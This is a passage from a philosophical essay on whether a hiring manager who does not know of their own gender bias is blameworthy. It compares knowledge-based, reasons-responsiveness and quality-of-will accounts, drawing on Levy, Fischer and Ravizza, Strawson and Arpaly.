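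Doris answers that having a capacity isn't enough. Someone who acts under threat still has the capacity to act otherwise, but the threat excuses them because it stops them from using that capacity. He thinks a better test, from the philosophers David Brink and Dana Nelkin, is whether the person had a *fair opportunity* to resist. It isn't clear that people have that opportunity when they don't know about the influence.

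The driver example supports Doris more than it first seems to, because the driver knows about the color blindness. But it also shows that people can guard against an error without noticing it in the moment, since the driver never sees the difference between red and green and is safe anyway. Similarly, Uhlmann and Cohen's participants stopped discriminating when they committed to criteria in advance, without having to detect a bias. So a manager may have a fair opportunity to avoid the bias without being aware of it, if there was some reason to think a precaution was necessary.

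Doris himself rejects the first step of the argument. Suppose someone makes a cruel remark and believes they are just being honest. We would still hold them responsible for hurting the other person's feelings, and we might say they wanted to be cruel, despite what they believed. Doris explains this by saying people can be responsible for acts that express their values even if they don't know what those values are. You can agree with him about the remark without accepting that theory.

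Vargas offers a way to keep part of the first step. He suggests that accurate self-knowledge could be an ideal for responsible agents rather than a requirement. He compares it to love, where complete acceptance of another person might be the ideal, but people who fall short of it still love each other. On this view, people who misunderstand their own motives might be less than fully responsible but still responsible enough to blame. This allows for a partial excuse, which the numbered argument does not.

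### The act, the facts and the motive

Even if people don't always need to know their motives to be blameworthy, the case of the nuts suggests that they need to know what they are doing, or at least the facts that make it harmful.

Levy defends a requirement of this kind in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argues that people are directly responsible for an act only if they are conscious of at least some of the facts that give it its moral significance. They don't have to be thinking about these facts at the time, as long as the information is guiding what they do and they could easily bring it to mind. They also don't have to think of the act as wrong. A thief has to know that the umbrella belongs to someone else, but doesn't have to be thinking about the ethics of theft.

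Levy bases the requirement on the global workspace theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the mind contains many specialized systems that share little information with each other, and information becomes conscious when it is available to all of them at once. Levy thinks a person's values and plans can bear on a fact only when information about it is shared in this way. Unconscious information can still produce complicated behavior, as in the case of Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove to his parents-in-law's home and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. Parks could steer a car, but on Levy's account the rest of what he believed and cared about had no chance to stop him. His actions therefore neither expressed his attitudes as a person nor were under his control in the way that responsibility requires.

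This supports Doris's view of the cruel remark. The remark is wrong mainly because it will hurt, and the speaker knows that it will, so ignorance of the motive doesn't excuse saying it. Someone might reasonably add that the speaker has a partial excuse for the *cruelty*, since that part of the wrong depends on the unrecognized motive.

In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher rejects requirements like Levy's. He describes a woman called Alessandra who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She has to deal with an unexpected problem there, forgets the dog, and comes back hours later to find it unconscious. All that time, she isn't aware that she is doing anything wrong, but many people would blame her. Sher thinks people can be responsible for an act when they had evidence that it was wrong, a reasonable standard required them to recognize this, and they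 failed to because of their own attitudes and traits.

It isn't obvious how far we should trust our reactions to Alessandra. Doris says that prosecutors bring charges in about half of the cases in which a parent forgets a young child in a hot car and the child dies. He suspects that people refuse to accept "I just forgot" because the outcome is so terrible, and he isn't inclined to blame ordinarily conscientious parents. Levy could say something similar about the dog. He could also say that Alessandra is indirectly responsible if she knew earlier that leaving a dog in a hot car was risky and did it anyway.

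Matt King and Peter Carruthers raise a different problem in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012). Theories of responsibility often assume that people have conscious attitudes, such as judgments and decisions. Carruthers thinks there may be no conscious attitudes of this kind, because we learn about our own judgments and decisions by interpreting our behavior, feelings and inner speech, much as we interpret other people. If he were right and responsibility required conscious attitudes, nobody would be responsible for anything. King and Carruthers think a theory of responsibility would be better if it didn't depend on conscious attitudes.

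Their argument doesn't directly threaten Levy's view, since he requires agents to be conscious of facts about the act, such as who owns the umbrella. But sometimes the fact that matters is an attitude, as in the hiring case.

| | Aware of the act? | Aware of the facts that make it wrong? | Aware of the motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandra, who forgets the dog | No | No | No hidden motive |
| The speaker who mistakes cruelty for honesty | Yes | Yes, the remark will hurt | No |
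| The hiring manager | Yes | No, if the wrong is choosing him for being a man | No |

The manager knows that the choice means rejecting a woman, but only the motive determines whether the choice is fair or discriminatory. For most wrongs, people who don't know their own motive still know the facts that make the act wrong, but a manager who doesn't know the motive is missing the fact that makes this choice wrong.

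On Levy's view, the manager isn't directly responsible for discriminating. Levy himself draws this conclusion about people who make biased hiring decisions because of attitudes they aren't conscious of. The manager knew the man's sex but didn't know that it was affecting how much education counted, so any commitment the manager had to fairness didn't affect the decision.

A judge who accepts this can still ask what else the manager knew. If company rules required writing down the criteria before reading the files and the manager didn't bother, the manager knew the facts that made this omission wrong. The same goes for a manager who skipped the training on bias. Blame for skipping these precautions is milder than blame for discrimination, but it doesn't require the manager to have known the real motive.

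Sher's view is less forgiving, at least for some managers. A bias is part of the manager's own attitudes, and employers can reasonably expect people who make hiring decisions to check for it. The difficulty is that managers differ in how much evidence of bias they have. A manager making a first hire may have had almost none, while the manager who hired 19 men in 20 decisions has had a great deal. If Carruthers is right about how people learn their own attitudes, anyone, including the manager, would have to learn about a bias from evidence like that hiring record.

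## Asking whether the agent could respond to reasons

Levy and Sher disagree about what a person must know to be responsible. On the reasons-responsiveness view, the judge starts instead with control, asking whether the process that led the manager to choose the man could have led to a different choice, given a good enough reason.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential version of this view in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that responsibility requires guidance control. You have guidance control over an act when it comes from your own mechanism and that mechanism is "moderately" responsive to reasons. They explain the mechanism as simply "the way the action comes about" (quoted in Russell 2002, *John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza Responsibility and Control*).

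They look at the mechanism because they think people can be responsible even when they couldn't have done anything else. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) discusses a man called Jones who keeps some money. If Jones were about to do anything else, he would first blush or furrow his brow, and the Devil would see this and make him keep it, so Jones can't avoid keeping the money. But he never blushes and the Devil never does anything, so Fischer thinks the Devil's presence doesn't affect whether Jones is responsible.

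Suppose a company's owner would have secretly overruled any manager who chose a woman for a job. No woman could have got the job, but the manager didn't know this and decided without interference. When we ask whether the manager could respond to reasons, we should ignore the owner.

### Recognizing reasons and acting on them

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, describe the two parts of moderate responsiveness. Receptivity is the ability to recognize that a fact counts for or against doing something. Reactivity is the ability to turn that recognition into a choice and then into action.

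Receptivity has to be regular. To check it, we keep the kind of mechanism fixed and imagine situations in which there is sufficient reason to do something else. The agent must recognize that reason in some of these situations, and the ones where they do must form an understandable pattern. In Todd and Tognazzini's example, someone buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. This buyer would have seen that $5 million was too much for the ticket, but not that $6 million was. Unless something explains this, the buyer isn't tracking the price, and we should doubt that they are responsible for buying the ticket. The agent must also be able to recognize some moral reasons.

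Fischer and Ravizza require only weak reactivity, which means that there is at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognizes a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. The reason doesn't have to be a moral one. They require so little because they think that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

Many philosophers reject that claim, and Alfred Mele's case of Fred shows why. Fred is so afraid of leaving his house that he hasn't been out in ten years, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would leave if the house were on fire, so he passes the test, but it seems harsh to hold his absence against him. In *Replies*, a response to critics including Mele, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is responsible, in the sense that attitudes such as resentment could be appropriate toward him, but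 they would not blame him. Fischer has since said that he would be open to a stronger requirement that people like Fred don't meet.

### Running the test on the manager

A judge can turn the theory into four steps.

1. Work out how the act came about, leaving out anything that would have intervened but didn't.
2. Keep that way of deciding fixed and imagine various good reasons against the act.
3. Ask which of these reasons the agent would recognize, and whether the pattern makes sense.
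4. Ask whether there is at least one case where the agent would have acted differently for such a reason.

If the man couldn't do the job at all, the manager would presumably notice and turn him down, which is enough for weak reactivity. The manager would probably also have second thoughts on learning that the man had stolen from his last employer, so the manager can recognize at least one moral reason. The pattern of reasons the manager recognizes makes sense too, because the manager is more likely to see a problem with the man when the problem is bigger. If all this is true, the manager passes the test.

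If education and experience are worth about the same in this job, making the same choice after the credentials were swapped doesn't show that the agent couldn't respond to reasons. The woman isn't clearly the better candidate in either version, so neither version contains a sufficient reason to hire her. The swap shows that the man's sex settled a close contest, but not that he would have won against a clearly better candidate.

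A more interesting test is to remind the manager that sex must not count. The manager might agree completely and still hire the man, believing that education is what counts. Such a manager accepts the reason in general but doesn't see that it applies to this decision. So a false account of your own motives can keep a reason from having any effect. But this is only one reason, and the manager would still notice many others. Fischer and Ravizza accept that nobody recognizes every reason.

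The manager can misdescribe the motive and still pass the test, because neither receptivity nor reactivity depends on what people say about themselves. Someone might sincerely say they bought the concert ticket for the music when they really wanted to impress a colleague. If the ticket had cost $5 million, they would still have recognized the price as a good reason to stay home and refused to pay it.

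Vargas, who defends a reasons-responsiveness view, says people can respond to moral considerations without being aware that these considerations are moving them. He thinks this sensitivity can exist at several levels, including conscious decisions, unconscious motives and the way we perceive a situation. For example, you might move your bag off the next seat as a tired stranger approaches and later say you were looking for your phone. If you wouldn't have moved it for someone who was just passing, you responded to the stranger's need.

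The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar suggestion about Randy, who forgot the bourbon. On one model from cognitive science, the mind keeps scoring possible objects of attention by how much attending to each would serve the person's aims. Randy never decided to ignore the liquor store, but the scores usually track what matters to him, so his forgetting may have come from a process that can respond to reasons. The encyclopedia also describes a view that demands less of Randy, on which a faulty score leaves him ignorant of what he should be attending to, and that ignorance might excuse him. The manager's case can be read in the same two ways, because a process that usually tracks candidates' merits gave the wrong weight to one of them.

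### What would fail

A process that no reason could redirect would fail the test. Russell cites the contrast between someone with an irresistible desire, who will act the same way whatever reasons they are given, and someone weak-willed, who would stop for some reasons. Suppose a hypnotist has made a manager hire whichever candidate is called Tom. The manager would hire Tom even after learning that he forged his degree, or even if he couldn't read. If asked why, the manager might sincerely cite Tom's education, as the manager in the hiring case does.

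This manager would still fail the test after learning about the hypnosis and describing it accurately, as long as the suggestion stayed irresistible. The accuracy of an agent's explanation doesn't determine whether the agent has control.

Judges should be slow to conclude that an influence is irresistible, though. Philosophers have often treated addiction as the standard example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people with addictions avoid using drugs when a police officer is standing next to them, and that some will give up a dose for a fairly modest reward. A judge could look for similar evidence in the manager's record. If the manager chooses more women whenever someone from human resources sits in, the preference is not irresistible, even if the manager is unaware of it.

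### A blind spot for the reason that matters

Responding to most reasons may not be enough if you can't recognize the one that counts against what you are doing. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't see yours that way. His way of deciding passes both parts of the test. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see.

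Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern is too strange to count as understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he can clearly see that her pain matters.

The manager might be like Tony, responsive to almost everything about the candidates but unable to see a woman's experience as a reason to prefer her to a man. Todd and Tognazzini consider several repairs to the theory. One that bears directly on this case is the suggestion that anyone who can recognize one reason of a certain type can recognize the others. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claims he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would think he was being obstinate or had never really understood why breaking the promise to Jim was wrong.

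They find this plausible but don't think it saves the theory, because Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason, such as reasons to do with pain. The idea does help with the manager, though. The manager would have praised experience if the man had been the one with more of it, so the manager can recognize experience as a reason. This fact reveals the bias, but it is also evidence that the manager was able to judge the woman fairly.

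Another repair is to require that the agent could have recognized the reason that actually existed. The hiring case has two such reasons. The manager could probably have recognized how much the woman's experience was worth, but it's much less clear that the manager could have recognized that the man's sex was affecting the comparison, especially if this was the manager's first hire. A judge who adopts this repair should therefore say which reason the manager is supposed to have missed.

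### Which mechanism?

The test requires keeping the mechanism fixed, but we can describe the same decision in more than one way. Fischer and Ravizza admit they have no worked-out theory of how to tell mechanisms apart. They rely on what seems natural and try to be consistent. According to Russell, they simply presuppose that every act has one intuitively natural mechanism, though two mechanisms can be of the same kind without matching in every detail.

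In the hiring case, we could describe the manager as deliberating about the candidates or as shifting the criteria to fit a favorite. The table shows what each description implies when the facts change.

| Change to the case | "Deliberating about the candidates" | "Shifting the criteria to fit a favorite" |
|---|---|---|
| The man can't do the job | The manager notices and rejects him | No sensible criterion favors him, so the manager has to decide some other way |
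| The woman has the better degree and more experience | The manager probably chooses her | The manager praises the man's "presence" |
| The manager must write down the criteria before seeing the files | The manager applies them | The criteria can't shift, so the manager has to decide some other way |

The manager easily passes the test on the first description but can't pass it on the second. The test counts only cases with the same mechanism, and whenever the man doesn't get the job, a different mechanism produced the decision.

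That verdict comes from how we describe the mechanism. We could excuse any thief by saying that the mechanism was "taking whatever was within reach," since someone who leaves a wallet alone isn't using that mechanism. A description can also be too broad. If the mechanism is "using one's brain," the hypnotized manager passes the test, because people who use their brains often respond to reasons.

A judge can avoid both mistakes by describing how the decision was made without including the result. "Comparing the candidates while already leaning toward one" is a fair description of what the manager did. People who compare candidates this way can still notice that their favorite is unfit and apply criteria they have already written down. The manager passes on this description, but the description still includes the leaning.

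Carl Ginet suggests testing the agent instead of the mechanism. We would ask whether the manager, as he actually was at the time, would have recognized and acted on a suitable range of reasons. Fischer likes the idea but suspects that the same problem will come back, because we would have to decide what counts as the agent "as he actually was." He is probably right, since someone could describe the manager either as a person who compares job candidates or as a person who always finds a reason to prefer the man. Still, Ginet's version may be easier for a judge to use, because it is more natural to ask what a person would have done than what a mechanism would have done.

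Even if the manager passes this test, the strength of the bias matters. Fischer and Ravizza suggest that the kind of reason it would take to change someone's decision could help us decide how much to blame them. A manager who would have chosen the woman if she had had two more years of experience is responsible on their theory, and so is one who would have chosen her only if the man had been unable to do the job, but the second has a much stronger bias.

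### Is the mechanism the manager's own?

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism belong to the agent. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually as they grow up. Fischer quotes three conditions. You must see yourself as the source of your behavior, in the sense that your choices affect the world. You must accept that you are a fair target of the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and respect. And this view of yourself must be appropriately based on the evidence. Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, sums up taking responsibility as an attitude toward a *kind* of process, in which you see yourself as the agent of whatever behavior comes from it.

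This seems to give the manager an excuse. The manager has taken responsibility for choosing people on merit, and would be appalled at the thought of choosing them for being men. If the second description is true, perhaps the manager has never taken responsibility for the process that actually produced the choices.

The best reply is that taking responsibility for a process doesn't require an accurate picture of it. Fischer and Ravizza say that their way of telling mechanisms apart doesn't require agents to know everything about where a mechanism's inputs came from or how it works inside. This must be right if anyone is responsible for anything, because almost nobody can say how they weigh one consideration against another. The manager accepts being the person who compares the candidates and answers for the choice, and that attitude covers the comparison even if the manager is wrong about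 how it went.

The condition about evidence doesn't change this, because it applies to the manager's belief that their choices make a difference and can fairly be praised or blamed. The manager has plenty of evidence for that, including that the man now has a job.

But ignorance of a mechanism's history matters to Fischer and Ravizza in some cases. In one example, Mary has always strongly supported abortion rights, but a surgeon secretly implants preferences that make her oppose abortion. Her new preferences respond to reasons, since she would support abortion rights again if she saw a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza still don't think she is responsible at first for acting on these preferences, because she hasn't taken responsibility for the implanted mechanism. She could do so later, perhaps after learning about the surgery.

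If Mary isn't responsible, why is the manager? Neither chose the attitude or knows where it came from. Fischer and Ravizza would say that ordinary practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning with implanted inputs. They contrast Fred with Judith, a peaceful woman who hits a friend after scientists implant a strong desire to be violent in her. Fred didn't choose his phobia either, but it developed in a more ordinary way, so they think the mechanism behind his behavior is his own. They admit that the distinction is subtle.

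The manager is more like Fred than like Judith, because the bias presumably came from family, colleagues and films rather than from surgery. The manager's belief in fairness came from the same sources. If growing up in a sexist society were a kind of manipulation that made the bias somebody else's, it would make the belief in fairness somebody else's too. Excusing the manager on those grounds would also mean denying the manager credit for everything good they do.

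The condition that agents regard themselves as fair targets of resentment causes a separate problem. Mele describes Phil, who lives like everyone else but becomes convinced that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. Since Phil doesn't regard himself as a fair target, he isn't responsible on the original theory. A manager could escape responsibility in a similar way by sincerely coming to believe that unconscious bias is nobody's fault, so the condition would excuse people because they hold a convenient opinion. Fischer is willing to drop this condition and keep the other two, and the hiring case is a good reason to do so.

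### When the false account hides the fault

A false explanation may be weak evidence that the manager lacked control on the day of the decision, but it can reduce the manager's chances of improving. A manager who knows that they favor men can ask a colleague to check their shortlists, but one who thinks they go by education has no reason to ask. The manager also sees each new hire as further proof of good judgment, so after 20 decisions they may be more confident without being any fairer.

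Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person who lacks control when they act can still be responsible because of something they did earlier, as when someone drinks too much and then does harm while unable to respond to reasons. They call this tracing. Suppose that by the twentieth hire the manager is so sure of being fair that they no longer consider complaints. If the manager dismissed a reasonable complaint after the fifth hire, when they could still have responded differently, the judge can trace some of the responsibility for the later decisions back to that point.

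Tracing works only if the manager had evidence to respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two doctors who give a patient the wrong type of blood. One is hurrying to play golf and doesn't double-check the chart. The other checks it, but the laboratory has made a rare mistake. Both act in ignorance, but only the first is to blame for that ignorance. A manager making a first hire is closer to the second doctor, while one who hired 19 men in 20 decisions had a record to check.

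The manager's later decisions are better evidence than any imagined case. The judge can give the manager the figures, explain how criteria can shift, and look at the next few decisions. A manager who starts writing down criteria and sometimes hires the woman has responded to a reason, even if they still insist that the earlier choices were all about education. If nothing changes after repeated, specific criticism, the judge should be less confident that the manager can respond to this kind of reason, and should consider whether the manager should be making these decisions at all.

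## Asking what the act showed about the agent's regard for others

Suppose the judge decides that the manager could have responded to good reasons. The woman who lost the job might object that this doesn't settle whether the manager thought less of her for being a woman, which is what bothers her. On the quality-of-will view, that question matters most.

P. F. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, points out that it may hurt as much when someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you as when they do it out of contempt. But you will resent the contemptuous person in a way that you won't resent the helper. Strawson thinks that resentment and gratitude are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that other people show us, and that they rest on a demand for some regard. We can make the same demand on someone else's behalf, and then we feel indignation, as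 a colleague might on hearing how the manager chose.

Sometimes an act injures someone mostly through the attitude it shows, as a deliberate insult does. The woman may therefore have two complaints, that she lost the job and that the manager slighted her. If a fair manager had chosen the man for his education, she would still have lost the job but would have had no slight to resent.

### What ignorance can excuse

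Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" suggest that the agent had the regard we demand, even though someone got hurt. We stop resenting the injury and go on treating the agent as a responsible adult. "He's only a child" is a reason to see the agent differently. We tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward young children and people with severe mental disorders, thinking about how to manage, treat or train them instead of resenting them.

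The manager might say, "I didn't know I was favoring him." On this view, that ignorance doesn't determine whether the manager is to blame. Not knowing your hand is there can excuse me for stepping on it, because I can do that and still care about you. But a manager who looks down on someone without realizing it still looks down on them. The manager has an excuse if the choice didn't come from disregard, whether or not they knew what it did come from.

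This is a long way from Levy's position, which excuses the manager from direct responsibility because the manager wasn't conscious of the bias.

### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, explains how people can deserve praise or blame for motives they don't recognize. She separates whether an act is right from its moral worth, which is how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. Kant's grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. This is right, but his reason has nothing to do with what makes it right, so he deserves little praise. Arpaly thinks that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the more deeply they care about those reasons.

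Agents don't have to think of the reasons that make an act right as moral reasons to get credit for acting on them. Wanting to do the right thing isn't enough, either. Arpaly imagines an extremist called Ron who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he doesn't, because he wants to be moral and she is Jewish. Ron gets no credit, because Tamara's ethnicity isn't what makes it wrong to kill her.

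Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, is the opposite of Ron. He is a white boy traveling on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for a loophole, can't find one, and sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when he meets two slave hunters, he can't bring himself to do it, and tells them the man on the raft is white. He blames this on weakness and decides he might as well give up trying to be good.

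Whether Huck deserves praise depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. If it was a reflex, like the human fondness for animals with big eyes, Arpaly would give him no credit. But on her reading, his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he has never put this into words. He apologizes to Jim, to his own surprise. Arpaly thinks he deserves praise because he protects Jim in response to the fact that Jim is a person, even though he doesn't know that this is a good reason or that he is acting on it.

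Arpaly contrasts Huck with Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, who sometimes felt compassion for the regime's victims and called it weakness of will. She imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he does this for the same reason as Huck, he deserves hardly any praise, because he usually overcomes his compassion with ease. Since Huck and Goebbels both describe their kindness as weakness, the difference in praise must come from how much each of them cares.

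Sliwa (2016) argues that an act has moral worth only if the agent is moved by both concern for doing right and knowledge that the act is right. If blame similarly required knowing that the act was wrong, anyone who sincerely believed their own excuses would escape blame. But praise and blame may work differently. In *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, Tal and Tierney (2023) criticize philosophers for focusing almost entirely on right acts, and argue that more than one kind of motivation can affect an act's moral worth.

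### Did Huck really misread himself?

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton thinks that Arpaly's account of Huck doesn't fit Twain's character. He compares her version of Huck to someone with blindsight, who can respond to objects without being aware of seeing them. When Twain read the episode aloud on a tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck says he can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong." So Huck is confused and torn rather than acting against a firm belief. Twain also introduced the episode as a collision between a sound heart and a deformed conscience. Holton concludes that Huck could already recognize what his heart told him as moral.

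According to Holton, Arpaly has replied that her argument doesn't depend on understanding Twain correctly. That seems fair as long as there are real people like her Huck. One of her examples is a student who preaches selfishness while waving a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, then loses sleep helping other students. Holton still finds it strange that Huck could treat Jim as an equal, know that they trusted each other, and see nothing good in protecting him. He says people who deceive themselves about morality usually do it to look better, whereas Huck would be making himself look worse.

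Holton's doubt doesn't help the hiring manager, who, like most self-deceived people, acts worse than they believe. A judge can therefore agree with Holton about Huck and still think that people often fail to notice their own disregard for others.

Holton also discusses an argument by Zoë Johnson King that would rule out cases like Huck's. She argues that if you have no idea that you are performing a certain kind of act, you perform it by accident, and nobody deserves credit for an accident. The manager could use the same argument to deny having discriminated. Holton replies with the example of cyclists, who turn by first steering briefly the other way to make the bicycle lean. Most have no idea that they do this, but they don't do it by accident, because they have learned it and do it reliably. A manager who picks the man 19 times in 20 isn't doing so by accident either. But the cyclist's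 habit doesn't reveal an attitude toward anybody, so a judge needs more than reliability to find disregard.

### Cruel people who think they are honest

An agent can also think well of a bad act. Arpaly imagines that Jeanne is very rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings, and gives three possible explanations.

1. Jeanne comes from an aggressive culture where people say "shut up" all the time, and she has never met anyone who minds. She hurt Joseph by accident and isn't to blame.
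2. Jeanne has had a long day and says whatever comes into her head, though it would obviously hurt him. She is to blame for not caring enough, which Arpaly calls a deficiency of good will.
3. Jeanne enjoys hurting people. She is more to blame, because she acts from ill will.

Jeanne could sincerely say, "I was just being honest," in any of the three cases, but her saying it wouldn't make the third case like the first. Someone judging her would do better to find out whether she also tells her boss unwelcome truths, and whether she is as quick to tell people things they would be glad to hear. If she is honest only when it hurts someone, honesty probably isn't her motive.

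Even if it is, she may still be to blame, because she could see the pain coming and it didn't stop her. So the judge doesn't always have to identify the motive exactly.

This is why the quality-of-will view can easily account for false self-descriptions. What Jeanne says about her motive is evidence about her will, but other evidence can outweigh it. Arpaly points out that people can care deeply about something without approving of it or even noticing that they care. Lisa may love Todd while believing she shouldn't, or without being aware of it. Similarly, Jeanne may want to hurt Joseph without admitting it to herself.

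We can still learn from her explanation. If she defends the remark as honest before anyone has complained, she may already suspect that it needed defending.

### Inferring the will from conduct

The drawback of this approach is that the judge has to work out what someone cares about from the outside. Arpaly suggests three imperfect signs of moral concern: what people feel, what they notice, and how much it takes to stop them from acting on that concern. Someone who cares about others tends to feel guilty about hurting them and to notice when a joke might offend, just as a bird-lover notices a bird on the roof.

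Conduct can mislead us about an agent's regard for others. Arpaly describes a teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years. We would take this as a sign of devotion to his students, unless we learned that he would be just as dutiful if he managed child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory. She adds that a corrupt lawyer might return your book more promptly than an activist who has devoted her life to global justice.

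Doris relies on patterns of conduct too. He compares judging someone's values to diagnosing an illness, where a doctor takes a history because a single symptom may mean very little. He also thinks other people can sometimes see our values better than we can, as when a former lover notices that you seem happier with your new partner.

A judge rarely knows anyone that well. The judge also has to be fair, and it is hard for people to answer an accusation once we stop taking their word for their own motives. If I have already decided that the manager despises women, I can read good manners as condescension and a denial as more proof. One safeguard is to decide in advance which findings would be evidence against disregard, then look for them as hard as for evidence of it. This won't help much when the record is short, and we may then have to conclude that nobody knows what the manager's attitude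 was.

### Expressing an attitude or merely fitting it

Kant's grocer charges fair prices, but his acts only accord with fairness and don't express any concern for it. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shoemaker argues that Doris, who ties responsibility to acts that express a person's values, needs a clearer account of this difference. Shoemaker considers someone who pays for coffee only when there are pictures of eyes nearby. They might value looking good in front of others, or fear getting caught. Almost any pattern of behavior will fit some value, so Doris may end up holding people responsible for too much.

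The same problem arises for disregard. A record of 19 men in 20 hires could reflect contempt for women, but it could also reflect a habit of choosing people who resemble whoever last did the job well.

Arpaly's account of the grocer suggests that we can tell these apart by finding out what the person is responding to. The grocer would presumably start to cheat if honesty stopped being profitable, so he is responding to profit. If the manager prefers men even for jobs that women have always done well, resemblance is a poor explanation of that preference.

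But finding what a choice varies with isn't enough. The coffee drinker's payments vary with the pictures of eyes, which may still tell us nothing about what the drinker values. Arpaly excludes reflexes because people who act on them aren't acting for reasons, but in practice it can be hard to tell whether something is a reflex. A manager's feeling that a man "looks right" for a job could be a reflex or a low opinion of women. Arpaly also admits that she doesn't offer a full theory of what it is to care about something. So the judge can rule out some explanations but won't have a precise test.

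Doris counts something as a person's value only if they are willing to use it to justify what they do, though they needn't know that they are willing. This helps to explain why responding to pictures of eyes doesn't reveal a value, but, like his account of defeaters, it is too easy on a manager who would be appalled to say "I chose him because he's a man." Arpaly's view seems better here because she doesn't require people to endorse what they care about, and few people would defend their contempt for others if they had to call it contempt.

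Some causes of a choice are too trivial to show what the person choosing cares about. Someone who votes for the first name on the ballot because it comes first isn't expressing a low opinion of the second candidate. A manager who tends to prefer whichever file is on top shows no disregard for the person whose file is underneath, although the manager may not care enough about choosing fairly.

Many people have a low opinion of women as professionals, but nobody has a low opinion of people whose files are second in a pile. Disregard is therefore a much more plausible explanation when the man's sex decides the outcome than when the order of the files does, though this doesn't show that this manager has that opinion.

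### Forgetting and other slips

People sometimes let others down without having any attitude that explains it. Murray uses such slips against Doris in *Why Value Values?*, citing figures that attribute 49% of American home fires involving cooking equipment to unattended cooking. Someone who leaves the stove on may have lit it because they love home-cooked meals, so lighting it expressed something they value. But if the kitchen burns down, their love of home cooking doesn't explain why they are responsible for forgetting the stove.

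Doris answers that we shouldn't hold people responsible for slips, or at least that responsibility *typically* goes with expressing values. Murray replies that we regularly do hold people responsible for slips, such as forgetting an anniversary, and that slips may be quite common. He prefers a theory based on capacities, on which people can be to blame for a slip when they could and should have been more vigilant.

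Arpaly's view handles the anniversary case better than the stove case. If people notice what matters to them, forgetting the date may be a sign that it doesn't matter enough, which is probably why it hurts. But some people forget what they care about most. Murray reports that about 37 children a year die of heatstroke in the United States because their parents forgot them in hot cars, and it would be cruel to conclude that those parents didn't love them. A defender of the quality-of-will view has to say that a parent whose forgetting showed no lack of care isn't to blame. I find that plausible, and it is compatible with thinking that people should apologize and make up for smaller lapses, such as Randy's forgotten bourbon, even when they don't deserve resentment.

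Murray defines a slip as intentionally acting against your own preferences. A manager who sincerely wants to treat candidates fairly might slip in this sense by treating one unfairly. If so, Murray could blame the manager for a lack of vigilance, while the quality-of-will view would blame them only if the lack of vigilance showed a lack of concern. The two approaches disagree most about a first hire, when the manager has no record to check.

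### Disregard or an error in processing?

In the hiring case we know that the man would have won with either set of credentials, but not why. The manager may give less weight to a woman's claim to the job, or may have good reasons to choose either candidate but think of the man's strengths more easily because men have held the job before. Murray similarly suggests that in choice blindness, people who are torn about a complicated question may defend a switched answer because it brings to mind the reasons on that side.

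Some further facts would help a judge to decide between these explanations.

| What to check | Suggests disregard | Suggests an error in processing |
|---|---|---|
| How the manager reads the files | Skims the woman's and looks for faults | Reads both with the same care |
| Whom else the manager favors | Men, whatever the job | Anyone who resembles the last person in the job, including women |
| What happens with more time | The manager still picks the man | The preference mostly disappears |
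| How the manager treats women at work | Interrupts them and forgets what they have achieved | Listens to them and gives them credit |

Each of these facts has other possible explanations. A manager can treat female colleagues well and still think women shouldn't be in charge, and a manager who interrupts women may interrupt everybody. How the manager reacts on learning about the bias is evidence too, though it also raises the question of what they owe the woman from then on.

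Even if the manager showed some disregard, we still have to ask how much blame they deserve. Arpaly thinks people are less to blame for failing to do what would have taken a great deal of moral concern, which is why stress and grief can excuse minor wrongs. So a manager who chose at the end of an exhausting day shows less indifference than one who had all week to decide. Arpaly also says that people who failed to hide Jews from the Nazis may hardly be to blame, because hiding them took a very rare degree of concern.

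The manager can't use other managers' bias as an excuse, however. Concern can be rare because acting on it is dangerous, as it was for people who hid Jews, or because hardly anyone has been asked to show it. Holton quotes Twain recalling that nobody questioned slavery where he grew up in Missouri. If common attitudes set the standard, hardly anyone there would have shown disregard by defending slavery, which can't be right. The standard depends on how difficult it was to do better, and a manager can easily write down the criteria for a job before opening the applicants' files.

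A manager who took that precaution, read the files carefully and was still biased has shown the woman little or no disregard. A manager who knew that the precaution protects people like her, and skipped it because it was too much trouble, has shown her some disregard. If the manager also routinely belittles women, the choice probably expressed contempt, even if the manager sincerely believes that education was the reason.

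## Asking the agent to answer for the act and for the false explanation

The answerability view starts from the fact that a judge who can't tell how much the manager cared about the woman can still ask the manager to justify turning her down.

### What people have to answer for

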